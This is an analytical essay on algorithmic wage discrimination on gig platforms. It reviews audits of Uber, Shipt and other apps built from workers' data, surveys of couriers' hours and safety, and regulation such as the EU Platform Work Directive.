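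The last premise is that milder remedies would fail. An explanation of the formula is less useful once the formula changes. Data cooperatives, in which workers pool their records, give workers information but no power to negotiate. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, Dubal adds that treating drivers as employees would not be enough either, because a company could still personalise pay above the minimum wage.

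Dubal therefore proposes a ban that workers cannot sign away. In one version, platforms could use only distance, driving time, location and time of day to set pay, on top of a uniform minimum for every hour worked. Dubal leaves open whether the ban should apply only to dominant companies and whether platforms could still offer bonuses that are open to everyone.

### Supply, demand and the question of targeting

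One objection is that varying prices help match supply to demand. If it rains at 6 p.m. and passengers request 100 rides while only 60 drivers are free, higher pay can bring more drivers out. A single rate all week would have to be high enough for that hour, or some passengers would go without rides. This objection applies to Dubal's definition, which includes formulas that respond to supply and demand. It applies less to the proposed ban, which would still let pay vary by place and time of day, though not in response to an unexpected rush.

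Matching supply to demand in this way requires prices that vary by hour and district, but not between drivers at the same place and time. Personal prices can still increase the number of rides. Suppose two passengers will each pay £20 for a ride, and two drivers are free. One driver will accept £8 or more, and the other £15 or more. If the platform must offer both the same pay, it keeps £12 by offering £8 and providing one ride, but only £10 by offering £15 and providing two. With personal prices, it can pay one driver £8 and the other £15, provide both rides and keep £17. The second driver then gets a job, and the first still earns £8.

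If the second driver's minimum is £12 instead, the platform would pay both drivers £12 under a single rate, because two rides would leave it £16. Personal prices would then cut the first driver's pay to £8 without producing any more rides. Such pricing can therefore create more work in one market and only move money from drivers to the platform in another.

Another reply is that unequal pay does not prove that a platform targeted anyone. Two drivers who complete similar numbers of trips may have started from different places, refused different offers or learned different things about the city. Dubal treats the 7% gender gap that Cook and colleagues found among Uber drivers as a result of how the company sets wages. But that gap arose when Uber still paid by time and distance. A ban on personalized pay rates would not have removed it, though Dubal's broader suggestion to end digital piece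 pay altogether might have.

The evidence about Uber's intentions is mixed. Dubal reports that in 2021 Uber told the campaign group Worker Info Exchange that the idea of prices based on profiling users was "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". She says there is no way to judge this. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* reports that in February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and spoke of targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. His remarks show an aim to personalise offers, but not that Uber pays drivers less because they would accept less.

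Dubal concedes that platforms may not be targeting the people who will work for least, but argues that they could. The argument is therefore strongest as an objection to platforms' power, because drivers should not have to rely on a company's restraint when they cannot check it. The claim that platforms already target these workers needs evidence from records.

### Predictability as part of fairness

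A driver may want to know what the next trip pays, what an average hour will bring this week, or how the platform calculates pay. Dynamic pricing can make one of these easier to know and the others harder. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) explains that before Uber changed its system in the United States in 2022, drivers there knew the rates per mile and minute but could not see a trip's fare or destination before accepting it. Under the new system, called upfront pricing, they can see the fare but not the formula used to calculate it.

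For someone who works long hours, an unannounced change to the pay formula is a bigger problem than variation between trips. Suppose a courier has an equal chance of earning £4 or £20 each hour, independently of other hours. Over a 30-hour week the courier would earn £360 on average, and most weeks would fall within about £45 of that. If the platform changes its formula and the average drops from £12 to £10 an hour, the courier loses £60 a week on average, and working more hours does not even this out. A courier who knows the old formula can plan for bad hours, but cannot plan for a change the platform has not announced.

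Predictability also affects who is responsible for a bad result. A driver who waits at an airport under a known rate takes a gamble, and any loss is bad option luck in Dworkin's sense. If the platform changes the rate for airport trips without telling drivers, much of the loss is closer to brute luck, and it is harder to attribute the lower earnings to the driver's poor choice.

This argument has limits. A steady £3 an hour is predictable and still too low, and many self-employed people have uncertain incomes without anyone treating them unfairly. But a plumber or shopkeeper usually sets prices and knows what each customer paid, while drivers on these platforms generally do neither. Dubal reports that when organised drivers in California calculated that their members averaged $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits, many did not believe the figure until they had worked through the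 numbers.

### Pooling 258 drivers' records

The most detailed outside check on Uber's pay comes from the UK, where data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, combined the data that 258 drivers obtained this way, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

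Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request the data on their behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, which took considerable work to interpret. The researchers used a guide from Uber to identify the useful fields and checked their reading with drivers and organisers. A program on a laptop in the group's offices then joined the files. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before analysing the data on their own computers. A session with 15 drivers helped them decide what to measure.

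Calculated hourly pay depends heavily on what counts as working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted time when a driver was logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay using both definitions, before costs such as fuel, and adjusted it for inflation.

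| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour by Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough figure for utilisation, which fell from 60% to 53%. About four-fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay per hour on jobs. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

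These averages include people who joined or left. Among the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them earned less than before. This drop of £1.45 is smaller than the £3.14 drop for all drivers, although the paper calls it larger. Perhaps the researchers adjusted only one pair of figures for inflation.

The 21 drivers who gained had earned about as much as the other 93 before the change, and the two groups' pay then diverged. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it seems, because grouping drivers by whether their pay rose or fell makes the groups diverge even if every change was random. The split of 93 to 21 is more informative, since chance would have produced roughly equal numbers. The two groups had similar hours and experience, but those who gained tended to accept slightly more offers.

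### How Uber's share rose while its average rate stayed the same

The records also include what passengers paid, which drivers could not see in the app. Before dynamic pricing, Uber kept 25% of the fare on every trip. Afterwards, its mean share was still 25%, as Uber has said, but its median share was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

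A platform can shift money from drivers to itself without changing its average take rate if it keeps a higher percentage of expensive fares and a lower percentage of cheap ones. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £2.50 and £10, and the drivers receive £37.50. If Uber instead keeps 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, the average of the two rates is still 25%, but Uber keeps £1 and £16, and the drivers receive £33.

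Binns and colleagues found that as fares per minute rose, Uber took a larger share and drivers earned fewer pounds per minute. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, Uber kept £8.47 after the driver's pay from January 2020 to February 2022, and £11.70 from March 2023 to October 2024, an increase of 38%. This amount is not profit, because Uber has other costs. Inflation in fares would have increased it even if Uber had taken a fixed 25% of each fare.

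The figures omit the year just before dynamic pricing because the field that had recorded the passenger's fare seemed to change meaning in February 2022 and change back a year later. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting passenger discounts and fees that go to third parties. Neither point changes the main finding that drivers no longer get a share of every fare increase, as they did when they were paid a fixed percentage.

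### Testing whether past pay predicts future pay

To test how predictable pay was, the researchers built statistical models to estimate it from more than 60 variables, including a trip's distance, duration and time of day. They trained a model on one year's trips and tested it on a later year's. If the model predicted pay poorly, a driver's experience from the earlier year would probably be of little use too.

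They scored the models using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The table shows some of their results.

| Year of the trips | Model trained on the same year | Trained on the year before | Trained on 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.92 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| 2021 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
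| 2023 | 0.86 | −54.02 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Binns and colleagues emphasise that a model trained on 2022 data failed completely in 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived. They conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' knowledge of the old system much less useful. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's data worked well again, and they accept that drivers may gradually learn the new patterns if the system stays the same.

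Their table supports this conclusion less well than their text suggests. They write that no data from before 2022 predicted the new prices well, but a model trained on 2017 data did slightly better for 2023 than for 2022. A score of −54 also means the typical error was about seven times as large as from guessing the average. A new pay formula seems unlikely to cause errors that large. A change in the data is a more likely cause, such as the fare field whose meaning changed during 2022, if the models used it.

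The test also measures only whether someone who knows a trip's distance and time could estimate the pay, not whether a driver could predict how many trips the next hour will bring. Since most of the fall in hourly pay came from waiting, uncertainty about the number of trips may matter more to drivers than uncertainty about the pay for each one.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period, and no comparison group stayed on the old system. Drivers at the session complained that many new drivers had recently joined, which could have lengthened waits under any pay formula. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers unhappy with Uber may have been more likely to take part.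 The change in take rates is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because take rates could not vary between trips while Uber charged a fixed percentage.

### Screenshots from Shipt and fares in Colorado

Workers in the United States have no general right to obtain such records, so researchers there have collected them in other ways. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) studied Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target. Shipt had paid workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to an undisclosed formula that it said would better reflect the effort involved.

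Workers texted screenshots of their pay history to a program that extracted the figures and sent back their averages. The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The researchers compared what Shipt paid for each order with what the old formula would have paid. One worker received $14.00 for delivering $187.55 of groceries. The old formula would have paid $19.07 ($5 plus $14.07).

The new formula paid 57 cents more per order on average, which Calacci and Pentland put at an increase of 8%. But 42% of the workers received less than under the old formula, and they were the same people week after week. Half of them lost at least 10%.

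This method compares two payments for the same order, so it avoids much of the uncertainty in the UK study. A change in demand cannot explain why one order paid $14.00 instead of $19.07. The comparison still doesn't show that Shipt targeted anyone. If the new formula rewarded effort, people who usually delivered expensive but easy orders would lose money every week even without personal pricing. The researchers looked for a pattern by state and found none. They could establish who lost money, but they couldn't establish why because they had no data on distance or shopping time.

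In *FairFare*, a later project, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured Uber's take rate with a drivers' union in Colorado. The researchers first considered asking passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers warned that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained, so the researchers instead used a payroll-data service that could retrieve both the fare and the driver's pay once a driver gave permission.

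The 45 participating drivers supplied data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24% by 2024, so the trend does not match the British one. The researchers could not tell which pricing system applied to each ride. They also excluded rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average take rate.

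Before seeing their own figures, the drivers estimated that Uber kept 55% of their fares. It actually kept an average of 33%, so secrecy can make a platform look worse than it is. But 33% was still well above the 21% the drivers considered fair.

### Do drivers who refuse less get paid less?

None of these audits tests Dubal's claim that platforms could pay people less because they will accept less. In a preliminary draft, Kala looks for evidence of this in 1.9 million trips by 647 American Uber drivers between 2021 and 2025. Kala treats a driver's rejection rate as a sign of the lowest pay the driver would accept. The average driver rejected 26% of offers.

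Judging by drivers' accounts, upfront pricing began in six states in March 2022 and in another 25 that September. Fifteen states in the data kept the old rates. Kala compares the change in pay in the states that switched with the change over the same period in those that did not. If pay per trip falls by 49 cents in the states that switched and rises by 50 cents in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 99 cents. This comparison removes influences that affect all states equally, which the UK study could not do.

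The estimated effect on a driver's base pay per trip, in dollars, is

$$-1.27 + 1.08 \times \text{rejection rate}.$$

A driver who accepts every offer loses $1.27 a trip, while one who rejects 26% of offers loses about $0.99, or 6% of average base pay. For every 10 percentage points fewer offers a driver rejects, they lose another 11 cents a trip, or about $14 over a month of 130 rides. These estimates are uncertain because they are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and other parts of the draft put the average loss at $0.69 or $2.41.

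Kala also finds benefits for passengers, who paid about $2.88 less per trip, and for drivers, who waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. With an average trip of 16.2 minutes and an average wait of 17.4, a driver previously earned about $28.90 an hour. A cut of 99 cents per trip and the shorter wait reduce that to about $28.50, or by just over 1%. For the average driver, shorter waits would therefore make up for most of the loss on each trip. Kala concludes that a complete ban could eliminate these benefits, and suggests taxing platforms' profits and sharing the money with workers instead.

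The finding about rejection rates has a simpler explanation than personal pricing. Upfront pricing also let drivers see the fare before deciding whether to accept a trip. Suppose Uber randomly offers everyone either $12 or $18 for the same kind of trip. A driver who accepts everything averages $15 per completed trip, and one who refuses every $12 offer averages $18. This gap would appear when the system changed, because drivers could not see fares and refuse the low ones under the old system, even though Uber treated both drivers identically.

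Kala recognises that drivers' pay can differ because they choose differently among identical offers, and tries to use the 2022 change to separate this effect from learning by the platform. But the change also made it easier for drivers to be choosy, so the comparison cannot separate the two. That would require data on the offers drivers refused, which the dataset does not include. The rejection rates also come from each driver's latest three months, usually long after the change, so they may partly be a response to it.

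Kala's result is compatible with the UK figures, even though the drivers who gained in the UK accepted slightly more offers. Kala measures pay per trip, while Binns and colleagues measure pay per hour. Someone who accepts more offers may earn less on each trip but wait less between trips.

### What a model shows to be possible

Kala adds a mathematical model of how a platform could learn from refusals. It has two rounds, and the platform does not know at first the lowest pay each driver will accept. Suppose a passenger pays $20 in each round, some drivers will work for $8 and the rest want $14, and everyone values a dollar in the second round at 50 cents.

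The platform can offer $11 in the first round. Drivers with the $14 minimum refuse, and the platform then offers them $14. Drivers with the $8 minimum gain $3 by accepting, but accepting reveals their minimum, so their pay falls to $8 in the second round. If they refused, they would get $14 in the second round, a gain of $6 that is worth $3 to them now. The $11 offer is therefore just enough to make them accept.

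This approach is profitable when the share of drivers with the low minimum exceeds

$$\frac{20 - 14}{20 - 8} = 0.5.$$

Otherwise the platform does better by paying everyone $14 in both rounds. If drivers ignore the future, a first offer of $8 is enough to identify those who will work for less. Kala infers that drivers could raise their earnings by refusing some good offers early on. This follows from the model's assumptions, but a real driver risks losing work and cannot know whether the platform is learning in this way.

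*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms* (Zhao and Li, 2025) simulates a platform that learns its strategy through reinforcement learning, in which software tries many decisions and repeats those that bring the highest reward. One part of the system learns which courier should get each order or bundle of orders, and another learns what to pay. The only reward is the platform's profit. The orders come from real Hong Kong food delivery data, but the couriers are simulated and differ in how much pay they require.

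At peak times, the choosier couriers got more orders and higher pay per minute than the others, but earned less per hour. The system gave them short trips and sent the long, valuable ones to couriers who were more likely to accept. In an invented example, a choosy courier completes three 10-minute trips in an hour at 40p a minute and earns £12, while a less choosy one completes two 20-minute trips at 35p a minute and earns £14. An inspector who compared only the number of orders, or only the pay per minute, would conclude that the platform favoured the first courier.

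The system gave choosy couriers shorter trips, though no one programmed it to. Its designers let it use each courier's past acceptances and refusals, and let it set a separate price for each person. A rule against using that information would address the cause more directly than a rule against intending to discriminate.

In Kala's trip records, choosier drivers lost less pay per trip, while in Zhao and Li's simulation, choosier couriers earned less per hour. These are different measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The simulation's results also depend on how its designers modelled couriers' decisions, and they are not evidence that any delivery company uses such a system.

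## What workers report about hours, safety and control

Trip records show what platforms paid, but not why a courier stays out until 4 a.m. or accepts a trip to a place that feels unsafe. Workers can explain why, though what researchers learn depends on which workers they reach.

### Who the researchers asked

The largest of the recent surveys covers 1,004 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux. Bousmah, Poperl and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Santé et conditions de vie et de travail des livreurs des plateformes*. Between January and July 2025, interviewers approached couriers at support centres and at the places where they wait for orders. Nearly all were men born outside France, 64% had no residence permit, and 74% rented their account from someone else.

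Interviewing people where they wait tends to overstate typical hours. Suppose half of a city's couriers work 10 hours a week and half work 60, an average of 35. An interviewer who arrives at a random time is six times as likely to meet a courier who works 60 hours as one who works 10, so the sample would average about 53. The French survey is therefore better evidence about people who make their living from delivery work than about those who do a few hours.

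Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) draws on interviews with 95 American platform workers, 65 of them in Texas, and on a survey of 127 workers in Texas. The organisation found many interviewees through two workers' groups, and others through online notices and personal introductions. A drivers' association hired local workers to recruit others for the survey. Of 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 127 remained after checks for eligibility, fraud and extreme answers. Human Rights Watch does not treat these respondents as representative.

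Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (May 2026) draws on interviews with "dozens" of workers in Kenya, Lebanon, India, Mexico, the UK, the Gulf and elsewhere. Unions and campaign groups put the researchers in touch with many of these interviewees, who may have more grievances than most workers.

For *When AI Eats the Manager* (2025), Fairwork interviewed 79 people who worked for 11 American platforms, including some for nursing and elderly care. Fairwork says that such interviews can reveal a problem but not how common it is. The same applies to Kumar and Narayanan's interviews with 16 Indian workers and to *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a Chinese study for which Meng, Shi and colleagues recruited 17 couriers and 23 customers through social media.

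### Longer hours to protect a score or earn a bonus

Workers in several countries say that targets keep them on the road. Uber offered one San Francisco driver a choice of bonuses over four days: $150 for 50 trips, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. The 50-trip bonus pays $3 a trip, but going from 60 trips to 70 adds $6.50 for each extra trip. A driver who aims for 70 and stops at 69 loses at least $65, so they have a strong reason to accept one more ride at the end of a long day.

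Human Rights Watch checked one worker's account against records. The worker, in Portland, Oregon, had joined DoorDash for a $600 bonus that required 250 deliveries in two months. After deducting 56 cents a mile for the car, the worker made $14.04 an hour over 308 orders with the bonus and $8.50 without it. The local minimum wage was $14. One order paid $10 for a 60-mile round trip, which cost $33.60 at that mileage rate. The records support the worker's account of taking orders that lost money to reach the target, but they come from only one person.

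A driver in Beirut told Human Rights Watch that keeping Uber's highest status requires many trips, a rating above 4.9 and cancellations of no more than 4% over three months. In return, the driver gets shorter waits and priority for some rides, but weekly earnings still vary sharply for the same hours.

Some scores do affect who gets work, according to the companies' own rules. When Human Rights Watch reviewed these rules, DoorDash was testing a scheme that gave couriers priority for the best-paid orders if they accepted at least 70% of offers and had completed 100 deliveries in the past 30 days, among other conditions. Instacart gave its top group of workers priority for orders at nearby shops if they completed 200 orders every three months and kept a rating of 4.7.

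How much income a worker loses from a lower score is much less certain. Shipt averages a worker's latest 50 ratings after dropping the lowest, and offers the best-paying orders to the highest-rated workers. Two four-star ratings and 48 perfect ones therefore give an average of 4.98. One worker in Michigan blamed two such ratings for earning less than $150 one Sunday instead of the usual $200. The published rule makes this plausible, but demand also varies from one Sunday to the next. The study of Platform X, which compared thousands of drivers working at the same time and place, is much better evidence of how much priority affects earnings.

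The French couriers reported working 63 hours a week on average, and 81.5% worked at least six days. For 305 Deliveroo couriers, Bousmah and colleagues compared reported hours with an estimate based partly on data in the app. These couriers reported 65.6 hours a week, and the estimate was 57.3. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the couriers describing a usual week, while the estimate covered a particular month. The estimate may also be too low for couriers who had switched accounts that month.

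Those hours are partly due to account rents and a lack of other work, not just to assignment software. Couriers who rented an account paid an average of €528 a month, which takes about 90 hours to earn at the survey's average gross income of €5.83 an hour, before any other costs. Couriers without a residence permit also have few other jobs open to them, and sharing out orders more fairly would not solve either problem.

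### Jobs accepted for fear of getting fewer

A driver in Nairobi told Human Rights Watch that refusing or cancelling trips lowers drivers' ratings, so they accept requests in places where they feel unsafe. The platform had suspended this driver several times, and suspensions there can increase from 24 hours to three days and eventually become permanent. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports similar accounts from drivers across a dozen countries. Simet and Bacciarelli both work for Human Rights Watch, so these accounts come from the same body of research. According to an article in Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch researchers also spoke to couriers in the Gulf who cycled in extreme heat because they felt they could not afford to refuse orders.

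The French survey suggests that this pressure is common among couriers who depend on the work. Just over half (51.8%) felt obliged to accept the trips and hours the platform proposed, and 74.2% said they followed its instructions for fear of losing access.

The fear has some basis. Uber says in its privacy notice that it considers how likely a driver is to accept a trip when matching drivers with passengers, and DoorDash says something similar about its couriers. In the Texas survey, platforms had deactivated 40 of the 127 workers at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the company later cleared them. People who had lost an account may have been more likely to respond to the survey, so the true share of workers deactivated could be lower.

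These interviews cannot establish whether a particular refusal led to fewer offers. But workers who believe that refusals are penalised may act differently even if they are wrong. For example, if a driver who earns £80 a day thinks that refusing an £8 trip has a 5% chance of causing a three-day suspension, the expected loss from suspension is £12, more than the trip pays. A driver who would give up £8 to avoid a dangerous area may therefore go there anyway. A platform that does not penalise such refusals can still cause this behaviour if it does not make its policy clear to drivers.

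### Racing against the clock

In India, some platforms promised customers delivery within ten minutes. A courier in Delhi told Human Rights Watch that late deliveries brought fines and lost bonuses. While rushing to complete an order, the courier braked hard to avoid a motorcyclist, fell and broke an arm. Workers in Kumar and Narayanan's study also complained of penalties for delays they could not control, such as those caused by traffic. In January 2026, after nationwide protests, the Indian government moved to restrict ten-minute guarantees.

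Accidents are common among couriers, but estimates differ. In the French survey, 69% of couriers in Paris and 47% in Bordeaux had had at least one accident while working. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Livreurs de repas une organisation du travail toxique pour la santé* gives an earlier figure of 26.4% for the Paris region. The surveys may have reached different kinds of couriers or counted different things as accidents, and someone who has worked 60 hours a week for years has also had more time to have one.

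Neither figure shows how many accidents happened because of a deadline. The French health and safety agency Anses asked the platforms' trade association for data on trip times, distances and accidents, but received none. According to the workplace safety institute INRS, Anses still concluded that automated rules for assigning jobs, setting pay and imposing penalties create risks to couriers' health. That conclusion is reasonable, since a penalty for lateness gives couriers a reason to hurry, but the size of the effect is unknown.

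### China's changes to delivery deadlines

Chinese platforms changed several lateness rules in 2026. In late July, the app began recording how long couriers in parts of Suzhou wait at red lights and adding that time to their delivery deadlines. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD Takeaway also promised trials in parts of Beijing. Platforms such as Meituan no longer penalise delays caused by extreme weather or abnormal road conditions. According to China's internet regulator, platforms have also reduced or removed other lateness penalties and now show customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute.

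Beijing went further in July with trial rules that bar platforms from basing deadlines on an average speed above the legal limit or recommending routes that go the wrong way down a street. Couriers told *Workers' Daily* (2026), the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, that wrong-way routes had since disappeared from their apps.

The newspaper also reports that platforms have changed how they assign orders to couriers who choose their own jobs. Orders used to go to whoever tapped first, and some couriers used devices that tapped for them. Couriers can still choose which orders to request, but the platform now decides who gets each one, based on factors such as the orders a courier is already carrying and whether the new one is on the way. This resembles Lyft's option of waiting for several drivers to accept and choosing the best match. Couriers said they could pay more attention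 to the road because they no longer had to keep checking their phones.

Little data on safety has been published. *Workers' Daily* reports that the Suzhou trial added an average of 71 seconds to each order and that couriers at one delivery station ran 20.9% fewer red lights. It doesn't explain who counted the violations or how, and it doesn't compare the station with any outside the trial. Other rules were changing at about the same time, so the drop may not be due to the red-light rule alone.

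Independent evidence of the effects is still lacking. The favourable accounts come from state media, officials, a Meituan researcher and couriers state media chose to quote. A convincing test would compare red-light violations or injuries before and after the change, both in trial areas and in similar areas outside the trial. Claims data from China's injury insurance scheme for platform workers could help, because the scheme covered 34.59 million people by the end of July.

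Stopping the deadline clock at red lights may have only a partial effect, because couriers are still not paid for the time they wait there. A courier who delivers 40 orders a day and waits 71 seconds at red lights per order spends about 47 minutes a day waiting. Someone paid by the order can still earn more by riding through, even with no risk of being late. Couriers also lose time to wrong addresses, slow lifts and gated estates. One told Xinhua that leaving the scooter at the gate and walking in and out used to take at least 20 minutes, much longer than the 71-second wait at red lights.

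### Guessing at hidden rules

In the French survey, 63.1% of couriers said that the platform did not tell them how it assigned jobs. In the Gulf, a courier described groups waiting in the same place while some received orders and others sat idle for hours. Without an explanation, workers have to develop their own theories about how jobs are assigned.

The Indian workers tended to think that people at the company decided who got each order, and they were partly right. Software makes most of these decisions, but people at the company choose its goals and which penalties to apply, so they are responsible. The workers also suspected that apps favour newcomers or people who work long hours, but nobody has tested this against the Indian platforms' records.

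A courier in Edinburgh told Human Rights Watch that when a rider refuses a £3 order, the next rider may be offered £3.50 or £4 for it. Platforms often raise the pay after each refusal, so the second offer could be higher without the app using any information about either rider. Couriers in Scotland now systematically record their orders and pay with help from the University of Edinburgh, and these records could show whether the same people keep getting the lower offers.

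Workers' complaints about unpaid waiting have better support. Workers told Human Rights Watch that waiting could take up 30% to 50% of their working hours, which is consistent with the UK trip records. A question in France's Assemblée nationale also cites increases in waiting time of 35.3% at Uber Eats and 16.9% at Deliveroo between 2021 and 2024. Dubal's interviewee suspected that Uber withholds rides from drivers who are close to a bonus, but this remains untested. Testing it would require records of the offers that nearby drivers received at the same moment.

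Couriers also adapt to what they think customers can see. Meng and colleagues found that customers often took a stopped dot on the map for laziness and a later arrival time for a broken promise, when the cause might be a slow kitchen or another order on the same trip. Couriers who feared complaints sometimes chose the route that would look right on the map over the fastest one. A courier might, for example, avoid a shortcut that first leads away from the customer's home. Showing customers a range of arrival times, as Chinese platforms now do, could reduce some of these misunderstandings, but customers still wouldn't know why a courier had stopped.

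### What choosing one's hours is worth

Many workers want gig work because they can choose when to do it. In a nationally representative 2021 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 49% of current or recent platform workers gave control over their schedule as a major reason for taking the work, and 35% said they wanted to be their own boss. Human Rights Watch cites these figures but did not ask its own respondents why they took the work.

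*The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen, one of whom worked at Uber, estimates how much flexible hours are worth to Uber drivers. The researchers used hourly records of when drivers worked and what they could earn. If someone usually drives on Tuesday evenings but stays home when pay is slightly lower, the lowest pay they will accept for that time is probably close to what they usually earn then. The researchers combined many such decisions to estimate how this minimum varies between drivers and from hour to hour.

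An example shows why the variation matters. Suppose an hour on Tuesday evening pays £12. In half of all weeks a driver would work for as little as £4, but in the other half, when a child needs looking after, the driver would want at least £18. A driver who can decide each week works only when childcare isn't needed and gains £8 each time, or £4 a week on average. A driver who has to work every Tuesday gains £8 in half the weeks and loses £6 in the other half, for an average gain of £1. If the driver's minimum in childcare weeks were £22, the fixed shift would bring an average loss of £1, and the driver would turn it down.

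The study estimates that drivers gain more than twice as much under Uber's arrangement as they would under less flexible ones, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work fixed schedules for the same pay. This is strong evidence that flexibility matters to drivers, because it is based on what they did rather than what they told a company or a campaign group.

But the comparison keeps pay the same, so it doesn't show how many drivers would accept fixed shifts in return for a higher wage, sick pay or paid waiting time. The data also predate Uber's move to trip-by-trip pay in the United States, and the estimate concerns the freedom to choose hours, not how fairly work is assigned within them. The estimate may not apply to people like the French couriers. Delivery provided most of the income for 91% of them, and 91% of those without a residence permit said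 they would not continue full-time if they obtained one.

### Valuing flexibility and still objecting

The same worker can welcome the freedom of gig work and resent the platform's system. For *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win*, Ilagan (2024) interviewed dozens of delivery and ride-hailing workers in the Philippines. One had left a rigid job as a security guard, and another needed hours that fitted around two children. The benefits were clear for people earning a little extra in their spare time, but those who depended on the work for a living described spending 12 to 15 hours a day chasing bonuses.

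In the French survey, 54.4% of couriers felt free to set their own goals, while 74.2% followed instructions for fear of losing access, so more than a quarter must have reported both. The two views are compatible because deciding when to log in is different from being able to refuse a job once online. A parent may be glad to stop work at three o'clock every day and still object that refusing a dangerous trip at two could mean fewer offers the next day.

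Accepting a job also shows only that it is better than the available alternatives. If a driver's best alternative pays £8 an hour and the app pays £10, the driver gains £2 an hour by working for the app, but may still reasonably complain if someone doing the same work gets £14 because of an unexplained score. When platforms reply that workers are free to leave, they do not address this difference in pay.

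Some remedies, such as not penalising workers who refuse jobs for safety reasons or allowing more time in bad weather, would not affect workers' choice of hours. Paying for waiting time could reduce that choice, because platforms may respond by limiting log-ins, as they did in New York. Workers who need the money most may still prefer paid waiting time with limited log-ins, but those who log in for an hour between other commitments could lose the flexibility they value most.

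## What platforms must disclose, explain and review

Nearly two-thirds of the French couriers said their platform did not tell them how it assigned jobs. A worker can demand four things from the platform. The first is to know which factors decide who gets a job and how much each one counts. The second is the reasons for a particular decision, such as why a score fell on Tuesday. The third is a review of that decision by a person who can reverse it. The fourth is a say before the platform changes how it assigns jobs.

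A platform can meet one of these demands and ignore the rest. Platform X shows drivers the formula for their priority score, but a driver who loses 80 points while in hospital may also need someone who can restore the points. Conversely, a support worker can restore a suspended account without telling the driver how the software picks people to suspend.

### A courier who gets a third fewer offers

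Suppose a courier in an EU country logs in for 120 hours a month in the same zone and at the same times of day, but gets 300 offers in September and 200 in October. If they accept 80% of offers and each order pays €5, their earnings fall from €1,200 to €800, or from €10 to €6.67 an hour. The platform has not suspended the account or sent any message.

Chance is an unlikely cause. If offers arrived at random at an unchanged average rate, two such months would typically differ by about 22 offers, not 100. But many other causes are possible. Customers may have ordered less, or more couriers may have logged in. The courier's priority score may have dropped, the software may now predict that the courier will refuse more often, or the company may have changed how much weight it gives to distance.

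It is hard to say which decision the courier should ask about. Suppose the software considered the courier for 1,500 orders each month, and gave 1,200 of them to other couriers in September and 1,300 in October. Only about 100 of the 1,300 orders lost in October reflect the change. If the courier asks why they lost a particular October order, the true reason will usually be that another courier was closer, which would have been just as true in September.

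So there may be no single decision that explains the fall. Or there may be an earlier one, such as an engineer giving acceptance rates more weight on 1 October, or the software moving the courier to a lower priority group. If the cause was lower demand, nobody made a decision about this courier. A useful right to an explanation would let the courier find out which of these happened.

### Rules, reasons and review under the Platform Work Directive

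The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is the most detailed law on these questions. Each member state must write its requirements into national law. The directive covers employment status as well as automated management, and most of its rules on automated systems also protect self-employed workers.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing what kinds of decisions their software makes or supports, the main parameters it uses and their relative importance, including how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. Platforms must provide a concise version by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Workers can also request a detailed version.

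The courier could therefore learn that the software considers distance, lateness and acceptance rate, and which counts most. If the platform had given acceptance rates more weight on 1 October, it should have told couriers beforehand. If it said nothing, either it broke the law or it made no such change, which would narrow down the causes. However, "relative importance" is vague. A platform might give percentages or only list the factors in order, and a list would not show a change in weight from 20% to 35% if the order stayed the same.

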